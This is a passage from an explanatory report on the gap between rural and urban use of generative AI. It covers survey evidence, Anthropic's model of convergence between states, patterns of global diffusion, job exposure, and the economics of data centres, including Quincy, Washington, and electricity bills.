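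Low education appears to be less of a barrier to AI than it was to the internet. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) compares generative AI use in 16 European countries in 2025 with internet use in the year when about as many people were online as now use AI. The typical gap between people with high and low education was about half as large for AI. Part of the reason is that Europeans are better educated than they were in the mid-2000s. The gap was 28 percentage points smaller for AI in the main comparison, but only 10 or 11 points smaller in two comparisons that allow for this change, which cover seven and eight countries. A rural county with few graduates is still at a disadvantage, but a smaller one than it had with the internet.

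Some evidence suggests that place has no effect of its own on AI use. For *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults between May and August 2025. In a logistic regression that held other traits constant, older people, women, people without degrees and people on lower incomes had lower odds of using a chatbot, but geography made no significant difference. Before adjustment, the share using chatbots was about 80% in the north, 81% in the centre and 80% in the south and islands.

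The strongest positive predictor of chatbot use was experience with older language software, such as machine translation and voice assistants. Each additional type a person had used was associated with 86% higher odds of using a chatbot. This suggests that a place can fall behind because its residents missed earlier technologies, even if nothing about the place itself holds them back now.

The Italian result is weak evidence about rural areas, however. Savoldi and colleagues divided Italy into large regions that each contain both cities and villages, so they did not compare town with country. Participants volunteered through social media, messaging apps and news sites, and 69% were graduates, compared with 15% of the population, so the villagers among them were probably not typical. The estimates are also imprecise. The odds for southerners were 0.81 times those for northerners, with a margin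 of error from about 0.58 to 1.13, so a substantial southern disadvantage remains possible.

Even if the rural gap vanished after adjusting for age, schooling, income, jobs and past use of technology, people in Floyd would still use AI less than people in Blacksburg and would still miss whatever benefits come from using it. Policy should then aim at skills and work, because living in Floyd would have no extra effect on AI use.

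### Broadband and devices

A lack of broadband could halve rural AI use on its own only if about half of rural people were offline and everyone in the cities was connected. Even in Kansas, only one household in ten lacks broadband, though the rural share is presumably higher. If a fifth of rural residents had no connection, and the newly connected took up AI at the same rate as their neighbours, connecting everyone would raise rural use from Microsoft's figure of 16.2% to about 20%, closing roughly four points of the 16.7-point gap between urban and rural use. This estimate is probably optimistic, since households without broadband tend to be poorer and would use AI less than their neighbours, and some of them already use AI on their phones.

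Many rural households use AI once they are online. Broadband Breakfast's *The State of Broadband in Rural America* (2026) reports results from a study of 838 rural consumers by Telecompetitor and Innovative Systems, which sells billing software to internet providers. Two-thirds of rural subscribers used AI tools at home, and half had connections of at least 500 megabits per second, many times what a chatbot needs. The AI figure includes use of voice assistants and smart devices, so the share using chatbots must be lower.

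Rural broadband providers are themselves slow to adopt AI. In a companion study of 132 of them, most said they were behind on AI, and only 1% had built it into their core systems. Skills and confidence in vendors mattered more to them than budget or data. These are technical businesses with excellent broadband, so a lack of access does not explain their slow adoption.

In Europe, whether missing broadband could explain lower rural use of AI depends on the country. The European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reports that more than 99% of people in both urban and rural parts of Ireland, the Netherlands and Denmark are connected, while Greece, Bulgaria and Croatia have the largest differences between cities and countryside. Missing connections therefore cannot explain any gap in AI use between Danish villages and Copenhagen, but they could still explain lower use in rural Bulgaria.

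### Need, trust and tools made for cities

In the EU in 2025, 64% of people who did not use AI gave lack of need as their main reason, according to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals*. Another 14% were unsure how to use the tools, 9% had not heard of them and 7% were worried about privacy or security. Garcia Luna reports that American firms with no plans to adopt AI most often said it did not apply to their operations, while about 20% had safety concerns and a similar share lacked knowledge of what AI could do.

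Some people who say they have no need for AI may not know what it can do. A roofer may be right that it cannot help him lay a roof, but he may never have seen software draft a quote. Savoldi and colleagues tried to separate informed refusal from lack of knowledge or access in a sample of 373 non-users. They found that 59.5% had decided against chatbots by preference or because they saw no use for them, and 40.5% either did not know about chatbots or could not use them. Among people who lacked knowledge or skills, 70.2% said help with understanding and using the tools would make a difference. Nearly a third of those who had decided against chatbots said nothing would interest them. Training could therefore reach a sizeable minority of non-users, and probably a larger one than broadband could in a well-connected county.

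Distrust may discourage rural use as well, since rural Americans are less likely than urban ones to expect AI to act in the public interest. Misra and colleagues suggest that such attitudes could reinforce differences in access and age. But few Europeans surveyed named privacy or security as their main reason for not using AI, which is evidence against distrust as a leading cause. Low use could also cause distrust, since people often grow more comfortable with software after a colleague shows them something it does well.

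AI tools may fit rural life badly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rural Proofing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a policy memo about health services in Kansas, argues that rural communities are under-represented in the data, design and testing of AI systems. For example, a clinic might buy software to predict which patients will miss appointments. If its developers trained it on city patients, it might attribute a missed visit to carelessness when the patient lives 60 miles away and has no car. Staff who saw a few such mistakes would have good reason to stop using it. The memo recommends that Kansas require agencies to check for problems like this before they adopt high-impact AI tools.

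The idea is plausible, but the memo does not measure how much poor fit reduces use, and it covers specialised health care systems rather than the general chatbots that Microsoft counts. A general chatbot can draft a letter for a rancher as easily as for a lawyer. Poor fit probably matters more when the software's answers depend on local distances, prices or patients, so it may limit what rural users gain from AI more than it stops them from trying it.

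## Whether the gap closes without help

Jobs, schooling and age structure change slowly, so if they cause most of the rural gap in AI use, the gap could last for decades. Yet Claude use became noticeably more even across US states in the six months to February 2026. Nobody has published the two rounds of county figures needed to see whether rural areas are catching up with cities. The evidence that the gap will close by itself is therefore limited to state data from one company, while the evidence against comes mostly from history and comparisons between countries.

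### Anthropic's arithmetic of catching up

The January 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* contains a simple model of how states converge. It starts from each state's AUI. Every quarter, the logarithm of each state's index shrinks by the same factor, β (beta), which lies between 0 and 1:

ln(AUI this quarter) = β × ln(AUI last quarter)

On a logarithmic scale, a state at 2 (double its share) and a state at 0.5 (half its share) are equally far from 1. A state whose logarithm shrinks to 0 has reached 1, which means it uses Claude exactly in proportion to its population.

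The *half-life* is the time a gap takes to shrink by half. After *n* quarters, a fraction β to the power *n* of the original gap is left, and that fraction equals one half when

*n* = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(β)

With β = 0.77, the half-life is −0.693 ÷ −0.261 = 2.65 quarters, or about eight months. A state that started at 0.5 would reach 0.59 after one quarter and 0.71 after eight months.

| β | Where the value comes from | Half-life | Time until 90% of the gap is gone |
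|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | Plain comparison of August and November 2025 | 8 months | 2.2 years |
| 0.89 | The same comparison, corrected for random error | 1.5 years | 4.9 years |
| 0.99 | Benchmark for twentieth-century technologies | 17 years | 57 years |

Small differences in β matter a lot. At 0.99, a state that started at 2 would still be at about 1.4 after 17 years and 1.1 after 50. The researchers treat a state as having reached parity once 90% of its gap has closed, so a state that started at 0.5 reaches parity at 0.93.

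### Why chance looks like catching up

The researchers randomly sample conversations from a single week, so chance affects every state's figure. If a small state supplies 400 of the sampled conversations, chance alone would typically move its count up or down by about 5%. The choice of week matters too, since a university might be on holiday or a large employer might be trying out the software.

Suppose no state's true use changes between August and November. Some of the states that looked lowest in August will have looked that low only because of random error in that week's data. The same error is unlikely to recur in November, so these states will seem to have gained, while some at the top will seem to have slipped for the same reason. Regressing November's figures on August's would then give a β below 1 even though no state had caught up. If random error made up 23% of the variation between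 states in August, β would be 0.77.

To remove this effect, the researchers used two-stage least squares. They predicted each state's August index from its mix of occupations, then compared the November index with that prediction rather than with the measured August index. The number of programmers in Virginia has nothing to do with which Virginian conversations happened to be sampled in August, so the prediction is free of that sampling luck. The corrected β was 0.89 when every state counted equally and 0.86 when larger states counted for more. Together, the uncorrected 0.77 and the corrected 0.89 imply that luck accounted for about 13% of the variation in the August index.

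The correction makes the estimates less precise. Only the 0.89 estimate is statistically distinguishable from 1, and only at the lenient 10% level, so the corrected figures are weak evidence that states were converging.

The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every state uses Claude equally, gives better evidence that low-use states were catching up. It fell from 0.37 to 0.32 in the same three months. Chance alone can make low-use states rise and high-use states fall, but it leaves the overall spread about the same. A narrower spread therefore suggests a real change, unless the August sample was noisier than the November one.

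Part of the real change may have little to do with people in low-use states taking up AI. The state index appears to count only conversations on the Claude.ai website and apps. Between August 2025 and February 2026, programmers moved much of their work from these to Claude Code, a tool for writing software that Anthropic counts separately, and computing's share of Claude.ai conversations fell by 18%. If computing made up 45% of conversations in one state and 25% in another, and 18% of those computing conversations moved elsewhere in both, the first state would lose 8% of its conversations and the second under 5%. The second would gain about 4% on the first without using any more AI. That is much less than the roughly 15% that a state at half the leader's level would gain in six months with β at 0.89. But the move to Claude Code also undermines the correction for luck, which works only if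 a state's mix of occupations has no separate effect on how its use changes.

### From two to five years to five to nine

The January edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index report* estimated that states would reach parity in Claude use per person in two to five years. The March 2026 edition, which added data from February, estimated five to nine. Use was still evening out, but more slowly. The five states with the highest use per person accounted for 30% of population-adjusted use in August 2025 and 24% in February 2026. If use per person were equal everywhere, any five of the 51 (counting D.C.) would account for about 10%.

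The January range reflects a choice of regression method, while the March range reflects how states are weighted. In January, the low end came from the plain regression and the high end from the corrected one. In March, the estimate is five years if larger states get more weight and nine if every state counts equally. If the March figures come from the corrected method, the comparable estimates rose from about four years to five with weights and from five to nine without, so the slowdown is mostly among small states. If they come from the plain regression, both estimates rose much more, from a little over two years to five and nine.

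Convergence appears to take longer when every state counts equally, which gives Wyoming as much influence on the estimate as California. This may mean that sparse places catch up more slowly, but the evidence is weak because the small states also include Delaware and Rhode Island, which are densely settled.

The February sample overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. A national television audience is spread across the states far more evenly than early Claude users were, so the advertising could have temporarily narrowed the gap.

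Nobody seems to have updated the estimate since. The main text of Anthropic's next edition, from June 2026, contains no new figure for convergence between states, and Anthropic's public dashboard was still dated June in mid-November.

### What the state averages leave out

Under the model, every state ends up at 1. The researchers checked that the regression's constant term was close to zero, as it should be if that is true. But the constant only describes where states are heading on average, so some could settle well above 1 and others well below.

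Some states will probably stop short of parity, because occupational mix accounts for most of the difference between states. Suppose a farming state's jobs can support an index of at most 0.7. If the index rises from 0.5 to 0.6 within a few months as people discover the software, extending that trend would predict parity in a few years, but the index would stop at 0.7. A group of states approaching different ceilings would produce a slowdown like the one between the two editions, though so would several other things.

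Claude is also a single product with a small share of users. If an accountant in Tulsa switches from ChatGPT to Claude, Oklahoma's index rises, but the number of Oklahomans using AI stays the same. Early Claude users clustered in technical jobs, so some of the evening-out may come from Claude's users becoming more like users of other AI products.

The most serious omission for rural areas is the difference between a state's cities and its countryside, because the state's index averages the two. The invented figures below give conversations per 100 residents in two states, each with half its people in cities and half in the countryside.

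| | Leading state, year 1 | Lagging state, year 1 | Leading state, year 3 | Lagging state, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 40 | 20 | 48 | 44 |
| Countryside | 20 | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Whole state | 30 | 15 | 34 | 28 |

The leading state uses twice as much AI as the lagging one in year 1 but only 1.2 times as much in year 3, which is rapid convergence on Anthropic's measure. Over the same two years, use across both states rises from 30 to 46 conversations per 100 people in cities, and from 15 to 16 in rural areas. The gap between city and countryside grows from twofold to nearly threefold.

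Real state averages are even less sensitive to rural changes, because most Americans live in metropolitan counties. In a state where 12% of working-age people live in rural counties, doubling AI use among them from 16% to 32% would raise the statewide rate by less than two percentage points. A modest gain in one big city could produce the same rise or hide the rural one.

The model could be useful if someone applied it to counties. In Microsoft's figures for early 2026, the rate of use in metropolitan areas is about twice the rural rate. If that ratio shrank as quickly as the corrected state estimate implies, it would be about 1.5 by early 2027. At the twentieth-century pace, it would still be above 1.9 then and would not reach 1.4 until about 2043. A second round of county estimates a full year after the first could make it easy to distinguish the two paces, provided Microsoft had not changed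 its method. Summer estimates would be harder to interpret because students would have gone home.

### Fifty years for the jobs to spread

Anthropic's benchmark of 0.99 comes from research on how new technologies spread across the United States. In *The diffusion of new technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) picked out phrases associated with new inventions in patents, job advertisements and company earnings calls, then tracked where employers were hiring people to work with those inventions. Silicon Valley and the Northeast Corridor produced 56% of the most economically important technologies. Hiring then spread outwards, but took around 50 years to disperse fully.

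The January edition describes AI's spread as roughly ten times faster than this. The comparison is loose because one figure is about use of a technology and the other is about related jobs. People in nearly every American county use social media, but the companies that build it employ their engineers in a handful of cities. AI could follow the same path, with a chatbot on every phone in Floyd and hardly any new AI jobs there, in which case both estimates could be right.

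Distance itself may be a minor obstacle to spreading the jobs. *The Changing Global Division of Labor in Software* (2026) follows new programming skills from the city where they first took off to other cities around the world. It estimates the "hazard", or the chance that a city without a skill picks it up at a given moment, and relates this to the city's distance from the skill's origin, its size, and how many related skills its developers already have. Bengaluru is nearly 14,000 km from San Jose, but how quickly a new skill gets there depends on whether people there already do similar work.

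This is encouraging for a small place with the right people but discouraging for most rural counties. By this reasoning, a new way of building software would probably reach Bengaluru before Floyd, even though Floyd is a short drive from Virginia Tech. Similarly, the Italian survey by Savoldi and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether ordinary people used a chatbot was experience with older language software. Both findings suggest that places that missed the last technology will be slow to adopt the next one, wherever they are.

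### Arriving everywhere, used unevenly

The longest historical record is at the country level. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), split the spread of a technology into the *adoption lag*, which is the time between its invention and its arrival in a country, and the *intensity of use*, which is how heavily people there use it after it arrives. A country with one telephone per household has a much higher intensity of use than a country with one per village, even though the telephone has arrived in both.

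Comin and Mestieri found a tenfold difference in adoption lags and an eightfold difference in intensity of use between countries at the 90th and 10th percentiles. Over two centuries, the lags converged. Steamships and mechanical spindles took far longer to reach poor countries than rich ones, whereas mobile phones and the internet reached both within a few years of each other (Comin 2016). But rich countries pulled further ahead in how much they used the technologies that both had.

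AI's adoption lag is close to zero almost everywhere, including Floyd, where anyone with a connection could use ChatGPT the week it came out. If AI follows the older pattern, early access will not prevent a lasting gap in how much people use it. The American state data are evidence against the pattern, because the AUI, which measures intensity of use, has been converging across states. The evidence from other countries fits the pattern better.

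Microsoft publishes the share of working-age people who use generative AI in the *Global North*, its label for richer economies, and in the *Global South*, the rest. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) covers the second half of 2025, and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) covers the first quarter of 2026. The table also includes the rise during 2025 that The Decoder reported and the second-quarter figures that IT之家 carried.

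| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Adoption grew more than twice as fast in the North as in the South in early 2026 when measured in percentage points, and Microsoft describes this as a widening divide. Relative to its starting level, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South, and in the second quarter it grew slightly faster in the South. The ratio between the two, which is the closer match to Anthropic's model, has hardly changed. By that measure, countries are neither converging nor clearly diverging, although the gap in percentage points keeps growing. At its second-quarter pace, the South would need about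 four years to reach the North's current level.

Anthropic's data on countries are consistent with this. The January edition found no sign that low-use countries were catching up or that high-use countries were pulling away, and the March edition found a slight widening. The share of population-adjusted use in the 20 countries with the highest Claude use per person rose from 45% to 48%. Income is much more strongly related to use across countries than across states. A country with 1% higher income per head uses about 0.7% more Claude per head, so one that is twice as rich uses roughly 60% more per head.

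AI use has grown quickly in some countries. In Japan, it rose from 22.5% to 24.7% in a single quarter, and Microsoft attributes Asia's gains earlier in the year partly to AI's improving command of Asian languages. AI companies had commercial reasons to improve their products in Japanese, so the gap narrowed without a subsidy. Rural Americans cannot expect the same boost, because the software has handled English well from the start.

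It is hard to say whether an American rural county is more like a lagging state or a lagging country. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity, connectivity, data, skills, management and institutions as what holds countries back. Rural counties share their electricity grid, language, laws and currency with the cities, which is a reason to expect them to behave like states. But they are short of skills and of the kinds of work that suit AI, and finishing the broadband network would not fix either shortage.

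### Whether users get better with practice

Even if rural people catch up in numbers, they may still get less out of AI. Counting conversations is a crude way to measure this, and it is becoming less accurate. In the June edition, Anthropic describes its users shifting from chats to long-running tasks that the software does largely by itself. It also found that a typical work conversation on a task from the best-paid third of occupations took about twice as much computing as one from the worst-paid third. Two counties with the same index could therefore be getting very different amounts of work done with AI.

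The share of people who use AI cannot exceed 100%, so its growth will eventually slow in places like Williamsburg, where more than 70% already use it, and other places can narrow the gap. The amount of work each person hands to AI has no such limit.

Late adopters seem to start with lighter uses. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of use on Claude.ai, and the average value of the tasks, measured by what American workers earn for doing them, fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. Newer users more often ask for haikus, sports scores and party food, while long-standing users more often ask for help with software changes, manuscripts and start-up fundraising plans. Because the index counts a haiku and a fundraising plan equally, it makes the states look more alike than they are in the value of what people do.

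The March edition also examined whether people improve with experience. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else, using Claude's own judgement of whether each conversation had succeeded. The longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. They might have brought easier work, so the researchers then compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a company, and the advantage fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after they also accounted for the model, the type of use and the country.

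If the advantage comes from practice, an early start would leave people in Blacksburg both using AI more and better at using it, so the gap in benefits would last longer than the gap in adoption. The March edition raises this possibility and warns that it could deepen inequality between workers.

The comparison cannot exclude two other explanations. People who signed up early may have been more skilled to begin with. The researchers matched tasks, but two people valuing the same kind of company can differ greatly in how well they understand accounts. Also, people who signed up early, had poor results and left are missing from the data.

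A made-up example shows how much those missing people could matter. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 50 succeed in 75% of their conversations and 50 in 60%, for an average of 67.5%. If 30 of the less successful ones give up over the next six months, the average among the remaining 70 is about 71%. That is a gain of roughly 3 points, the same as in Anthropic's like-for-like comparison, though nobody's own success rate has improved.

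Following the same people from their first week would separate the effect of learning from the effect of people dropping out. The researchers say they hope to do this as their data build up, but the main text of the June edition does not report such a test. It does report a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, linked to their usage records, in which 68% said they learned more with AI. People who handed over whole tasks were about as likely to say so as people who worked through them step by step. These are self-reports, though, and the sample included only Claude's more regular users.

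Even if practice explained the whole 4-point difference, latecomers would face a fairly small handicap. The plumber in Floyd would have about four more failures per hundred requests than someone with the same tasks and an older account, and six months of regular use might remove much of the difference. Education could matter for longer, because a county's level of schooling will change much more slowly than its software. Across American states, the reading level of people's prompts and the reading level of Claude's answers have a correlation above 0.92. Some of that must reflect harder questions getting harder answers, but it also fits the January edition's suggestion that better-educated places may gain more from AI at the same rate of adoption.

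## Where the income, jobs and costs of AI fall

A retired man in Floyd who never opens a chatbot can gain or lose from AI. His pension fund may own shares in Microsoft, his niece may lose her bookkeeping job, a company may build a data centre beside his land, and he may pay less to have his taxes done. Rural places could come out ahead on some of these effects while still using AI less than cities do.

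Some figures on these effects are measurements from studies that compared jobs, pay or bills in places where a change happened with those in similar places where it didn't. Others are model estimates based on assumptions about how money moves through an economy. The modelled job figures tend to be much larger than the measured ones.

### Why AI companies and their pay gather in cities

Profits from AI go to shareholders, who can live anywhere, so a Floyd household gets a share only if it owns stock, directly or through a pension. Salaries are much more concentrated near the companies' offices. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, Google, Meta and Nvidia are a short drive to the south, and Microsoft and Amazon are in the Seattle area.

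Economists call the advantage of being near similar firms and workers *agglomeration*. A start-up that needs someone who has trained large AI models can find candidates in San Francisco within days. In Floyd it would have to persuade a candidate to move there, and she would want extra pay for the risk that the company would fail and she would have to move again. The start-up therefore pays San Francisco rents, and its presence gives other engineers another reason to live there. People also learn from the colleagues and rivals they meet.

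AI could weaken one attraction of cities, the chance to learn from colleagues nearby. An accountant working alone in Floyd can now ask software the questions that a city accountant asks the partner next door. But software doesn't give her a city's choice of employers or its large number of clients.

Evidence from Beijing suggests that jobs exposed to generative AI remained concentrated in the city's core during the first two years of chatbots. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, scored nearly five million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 for exposure to generative AI. The most exposed jobs were concentrated in the technology, finance and business districts, and the concentration in the core grew over the period. After ChatGPT's release, exposed work also spread to a new municipal centre, but hardly at all to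 the outer counties. The researchers attribute this pattern to face-to-face contact and the exchange of knowledge, though they did not test that explanation directly.

Being at the centre did not protect workers' pay. In Chinese neighbourhoods whose exposure to AI in 2018 was one standard deviation higher, advertised wages fell by about 14% relative to others after ChatGPT came out. The effect was smaller in 2024 than in 2023 and no longer statistically significant. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so any effect must have come through other tools or employers' expectations. Still, a city could gain high-paying jobs at AI companies while AI holds down the pay of its other office workers.

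### Job losses and how hard they are to recover from

AI threatens a smaller share of jobs in the countryside than in cities, at least for now. In *Measuring AI exposure in U.S. agri-food labor markets*, Yao and Shanoyan (2026) modelled the exposure of every American county. Because many small counties lack detailed occupation data, they used the broad occupation groups in a Census Bureau survey. Exposure falls as counties become more rural, and is generally lower in those that depend on farming, mining or manufacturing. Across states, the scores have a correlation of 0.93 with an established task-based measure, but this is weaker evidence of their accuracy for a county of 3,000 people.

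Yao and Shanoyan then looked at employment records and found that, in highly exposed urban counties, job growth among younger workers weakened relative to older workers after 2022. They did not find this in their broader sample of rural counties, and it was less pronounced in farming counties. These measured trends don't prove that AI caused the difference.

This pattern fits national findings from the Dallas Fed, which show that employment has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others only among younger workers. The effect on overall unemployment has been slight so far. Most of the fall comes from fewer young people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce, rather than from layoffs.

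Rural counties that send their young people to cities could suffer from the loss of entry-level office work without losing any office jobs of their own, so county figures may not fully show the harm. If a 22-year-old from Floyd would have joined an insurance company in Richmond and now stays home and waits tables, the missing job is in Richmond's statistics.

Exposure to AI might also benefit a place. Johnston and Makridis, whose results appear in Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, compared local industries across states and found that those with one standard deviation more exposure had about 7% higher output and about 4% higher employment. This doesn't contradict the evidence on young workers, because total employment can grow while openings for beginners shrink. But if Johnston and Makridis are right, low exposure means that rural areas are missing out on growth as well as avoiding losses.

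Rural workers who do lose jobs may have more trouble finding new ones. In *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give three reasons: thin labour markets have fewer vacancies, new kinds of work mostly appear in cities, and the skills that complement AI are scarcer outside them. Their numbers come from an illustrative panel of 120 regions in no named country, so only their argument is useful. Bleakley and Lin (2012) provide better evidence, finding that changing jobs costs workers less in densely populated areas.

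If AI eliminates the same share of exposed jobs everywhere, rural areas would suffer a larger lasting loss than cities only if displaced rural workers failed to find comparable work more than about one and a half times as often as urban ones. Tran and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that generative AI exposes about 32% of urban workers and 21% of rural ones in richer countries. If one in ten exposed jobs disappeared, 3.2% of urban workers and 2.1% of rural workers would lose their jobs. If a quarter of the displaced urban workers never found comparable work, the lasting loss would be 0.8% of the urban workforce. The rural loss would match that if 38% of displaced rural workers never found comparable work. A gap that large is plausible, but Bleakley and Lin's result does not establish it.

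The places most at risk may be small cities rather than farm counties. *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combines exposure to AI with an index of savings, age, transferable skills and local density. Of 37.1 million highly exposed American workers, it places 26.5 million in occupations with above-average capacity to change jobs and 6.1 million in occupations with little. Most of this vulnerable group do clerical work, and 86% are women. The group's share of employment is highest in smaller metropolitan areas and college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma. A university town can therefore lead the country in AI use while its departmental secretaries are among the workers most at risk.

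These are estimates of vulnerability, not observed job losses, and they vary with the method. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, another version of the study that covers 300 occupations instead of 356, counts 3.3 million vulnerable workers.

All of this assumes that AI mainly affects office work. Earlier automation mostly disrupted the work of less-educated, lower-paid people, according to Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts*, whereas generative AI cannot yet do manual work. Better robots would put rural jobs at greater risk. The Joint Center's *Opportunities and Challenges of AI for Black Workers in the Rural South* (2026) raises this concern about Black workers, who are over-represented in 17 of the 30 occupations most vulnerable to automation, in fields such as manufacturing, food service and security. The over-representation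 is small, at 13.7% against 12.3% of the general population.

### Permanent jobs in data centres

Data centres, which are buildings full of computers with their own power and cooling equipment, are the part of the AI industry most likely to move to the countryside. According to Pew figures cited in *Data Centers vs. Factories* (Seo, 2026), 87% of existing AI data centres are in urban areas, but companies plan to put 67% of new ones in rural counties.

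Building a data centre can take thousands of workers, but many are specialist contractors from elsewhere, according to Oklahoma State University Extension's *The Economics of Data Centers*. A finished data centre needs few people. KUOW's *A small town in Central Washington is Microsoft’s answer* reports that each one in Quincy, Washington, can run with 50 employees or fewer.

Companies choose places that already have good power, fibre and growth prospects, so it is hard to tell how much of a county's later growth a data centre caused. In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright addressed this by comparing places that got a data centre with places where a company announced one and then cancelled it. They found that employment in data processing rose by 56% over the first decade after a large data centre opened. That sector is small, so the gain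 was roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages didn't change, and house prices rose by 2% to 5%, which helps owners and hurts renters. The comparison is imperfect because companies may cancel projects in places with weak power supplies or strong opposition.

Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* has the most relevant result for sparse places. Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng found that employment in counties with data centers rose by about 3.5% on average and wages by 5%, but the gains in jobs and new businesses were all in metropolitan counties. The other counties had no measurable gain except a small fall in unemployment. The spending went to cities because suppliers, contractors and engineers were already there.

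Industry figures are larger because they come from input-output models. As *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains, these models count jobs at suppliers and jobs that depend on workers' household spending, as well as jobs inside the data centre. They do not subtract the work those people would have had anyway. A PwC report commissioned by the industry's trade group estimated that data centres in Washington State directly provided 8,990 jobs in 2023 and contributed 47,960 in total.

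Even these models give less encouraging results for rural areas. Seo modelled the effect of adding 100 jobs in data centres, car plants or food factories, both in Arkansas as a whole and in its four most sparsely populated counties. Statewide, data centres performed about as well as food factories. In the rural counties, they generally created fewer additional jobs than manufacturing because they buy specialised equipment and services from outside. Projects with 100 jobs each would also differ greatly in size, since a data centre with 100 employees is an enormous investment.

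### Grant County, Washington

Quincy, in Grant County, had about 5,000 people and an economy based on potatoes and fruit when Microsoft opened a data centre there in 2007. It now has about 8,500 people, and the county has 29 data centres, according to GeekWire. The jobs and tax figures in the table come from the Washington Data Center Workgroup's *Tax Revenue & Economic Development Subgroup Findings* (2025), an official review, and the electricity bills come from the Tulsa Flyer.

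| | 2006 | 2025 or latest |
|---|---|---|
| People working directly for Quincy's data centres | 0 | about 900 |
| Assessed property of the county's ten largest taxpayers | $313 million | $6.1 billion |
| Tax those ten paid | $4.2 million | $54.3 million |
| Quincy's city property tax per $1,000 of value | $3.12 | $0.88 |
| Average monthly household electricity bill | $70 | $106 |

Seven of Quincy's ten largest taxpayers are now data centres. At the new property tax rate, the owner of a house assessed at $300,000 would pay the city $263 a year instead of $936. Even so, the city has paved most of its streets and built a new city hall and fire station, and the town has a new hospital and a $65 million high school.

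These gains depend on Washington's tax rules. The state exempts data centres' servers and power equipment from sales tax, which cost it more than $118 million in 2023, but gives them no property tax break. Taxpayers across the state therefore bear the cost of the incentive, while the host town collects property tax in full. Oregon, Ohio, Georgia and Indiana offer property tax breaks, so a town in one of those states might collect much less.

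Sources disagree about whether counties need to offer tax breaks to attract data centres. Bahar and Wright's Brookings article estimates that incentives equal about 2% of construction investment for the biggest companies' own data centres, and argues that power, land and fibre decide where those go. The Washington workgroup cites audits in Virginia and Georgia, which concluded that up to 90% of the investment would not have happened without incentives. If Bahar and Wright are right, rural counties could refuse to cut property taxes and still attract projects. *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* (Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally, 2026) also argues that communities can now bargain harder, because companies are competing for large sites and grid access.

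Quincy's poverty rate fell from 29.4% in 2013 to 13.1% in 2023. Data centres probably account for some of the drop, since they pay much better than the french fry plant. But the town also gained thousands of residents, and when better-paid people move in, the poverty rate falls even if nobody already there earns more. Many of the data centres' technical staff commute from larger cities.

Most residents who spoke to the Tulsa Flyer were content. Raymond Clark, a retired truck driver, said, "You don't even notice they're here, except for the money they bring in." The schools superintendent, Nik Bergman, said that local graduates' only options used to be farm work or food processing. Patty Martin, a former mayor, objects to the 640 diesel generators that the data centres have permits to run if the grid fails. "We're not an agricultural town anymore, we're a corporate town," she said. She ran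 for mayor again in 2013 and lost by two to one.

Some of the costs fall on people outside Quincy. Alan Rasmussen, who lives 11 miles south of the city, is fighting the loss of half an acre to a new power line that the data centres need. Data centres use only about 10% of Quincy's water, and food processors use nearly six times as much, but the city has allocated almost all of its supply.

Quincy has had many data centres over two decades, and some of the cheapest power in the country. A county that gets one large project may see a very different balance of benefits and costs. In Lowndes County, Alabama, a company proposes to spend up to $33 billion on a data centre. Days before the November midterms, signs opposing the project outnumbered election signs there, according to Marketplace's *Wary of data center health impacts, some rural Alabamians are fighting back* (2026).

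### Electricity bills

A data centre can raise or lower its neighbours' electricity bills. Ignoring profit, the average price is

price per kilowatt-hour = (yearly fixed costs ÷ kilowatt-hours sold) + running cost per kilowatt-hour

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $60 million a year, sells a billion kilowatt-hours a year and has a running cost of 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then doubles its sales. If the new lines and power stations cost $40 million a year, the price falls to 9 cents, because the old fixed costs are spread over more sales. If they cost $80 million a year, the price rises to 11 cents.

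Until recently, data centres seem to have slightly lowered household electricity rates. In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate that each 10% increase in a state's data centre capacity lowered average household rates by about 0.4% between 2015 and 2024. Because cheap power may itself attract data centres, they used the length of each state's planned interstate highways in 1947, which helps predict where data centres went but should have no effect of its own on electricity prices. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute that utilities fund.

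County-level studies find the opposite. Yue and Zeng estimate a rise of about 5% in areas where they could measure it cleanly. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, also find higher prices in counties where data centres grew more between 1995 and 2020, but the effect disappears when they compare counties within the same state. Data centres may have gone to states where prices were rising anyway, or utilities may have spread the cost so widely that neighbouring counties paid it too.

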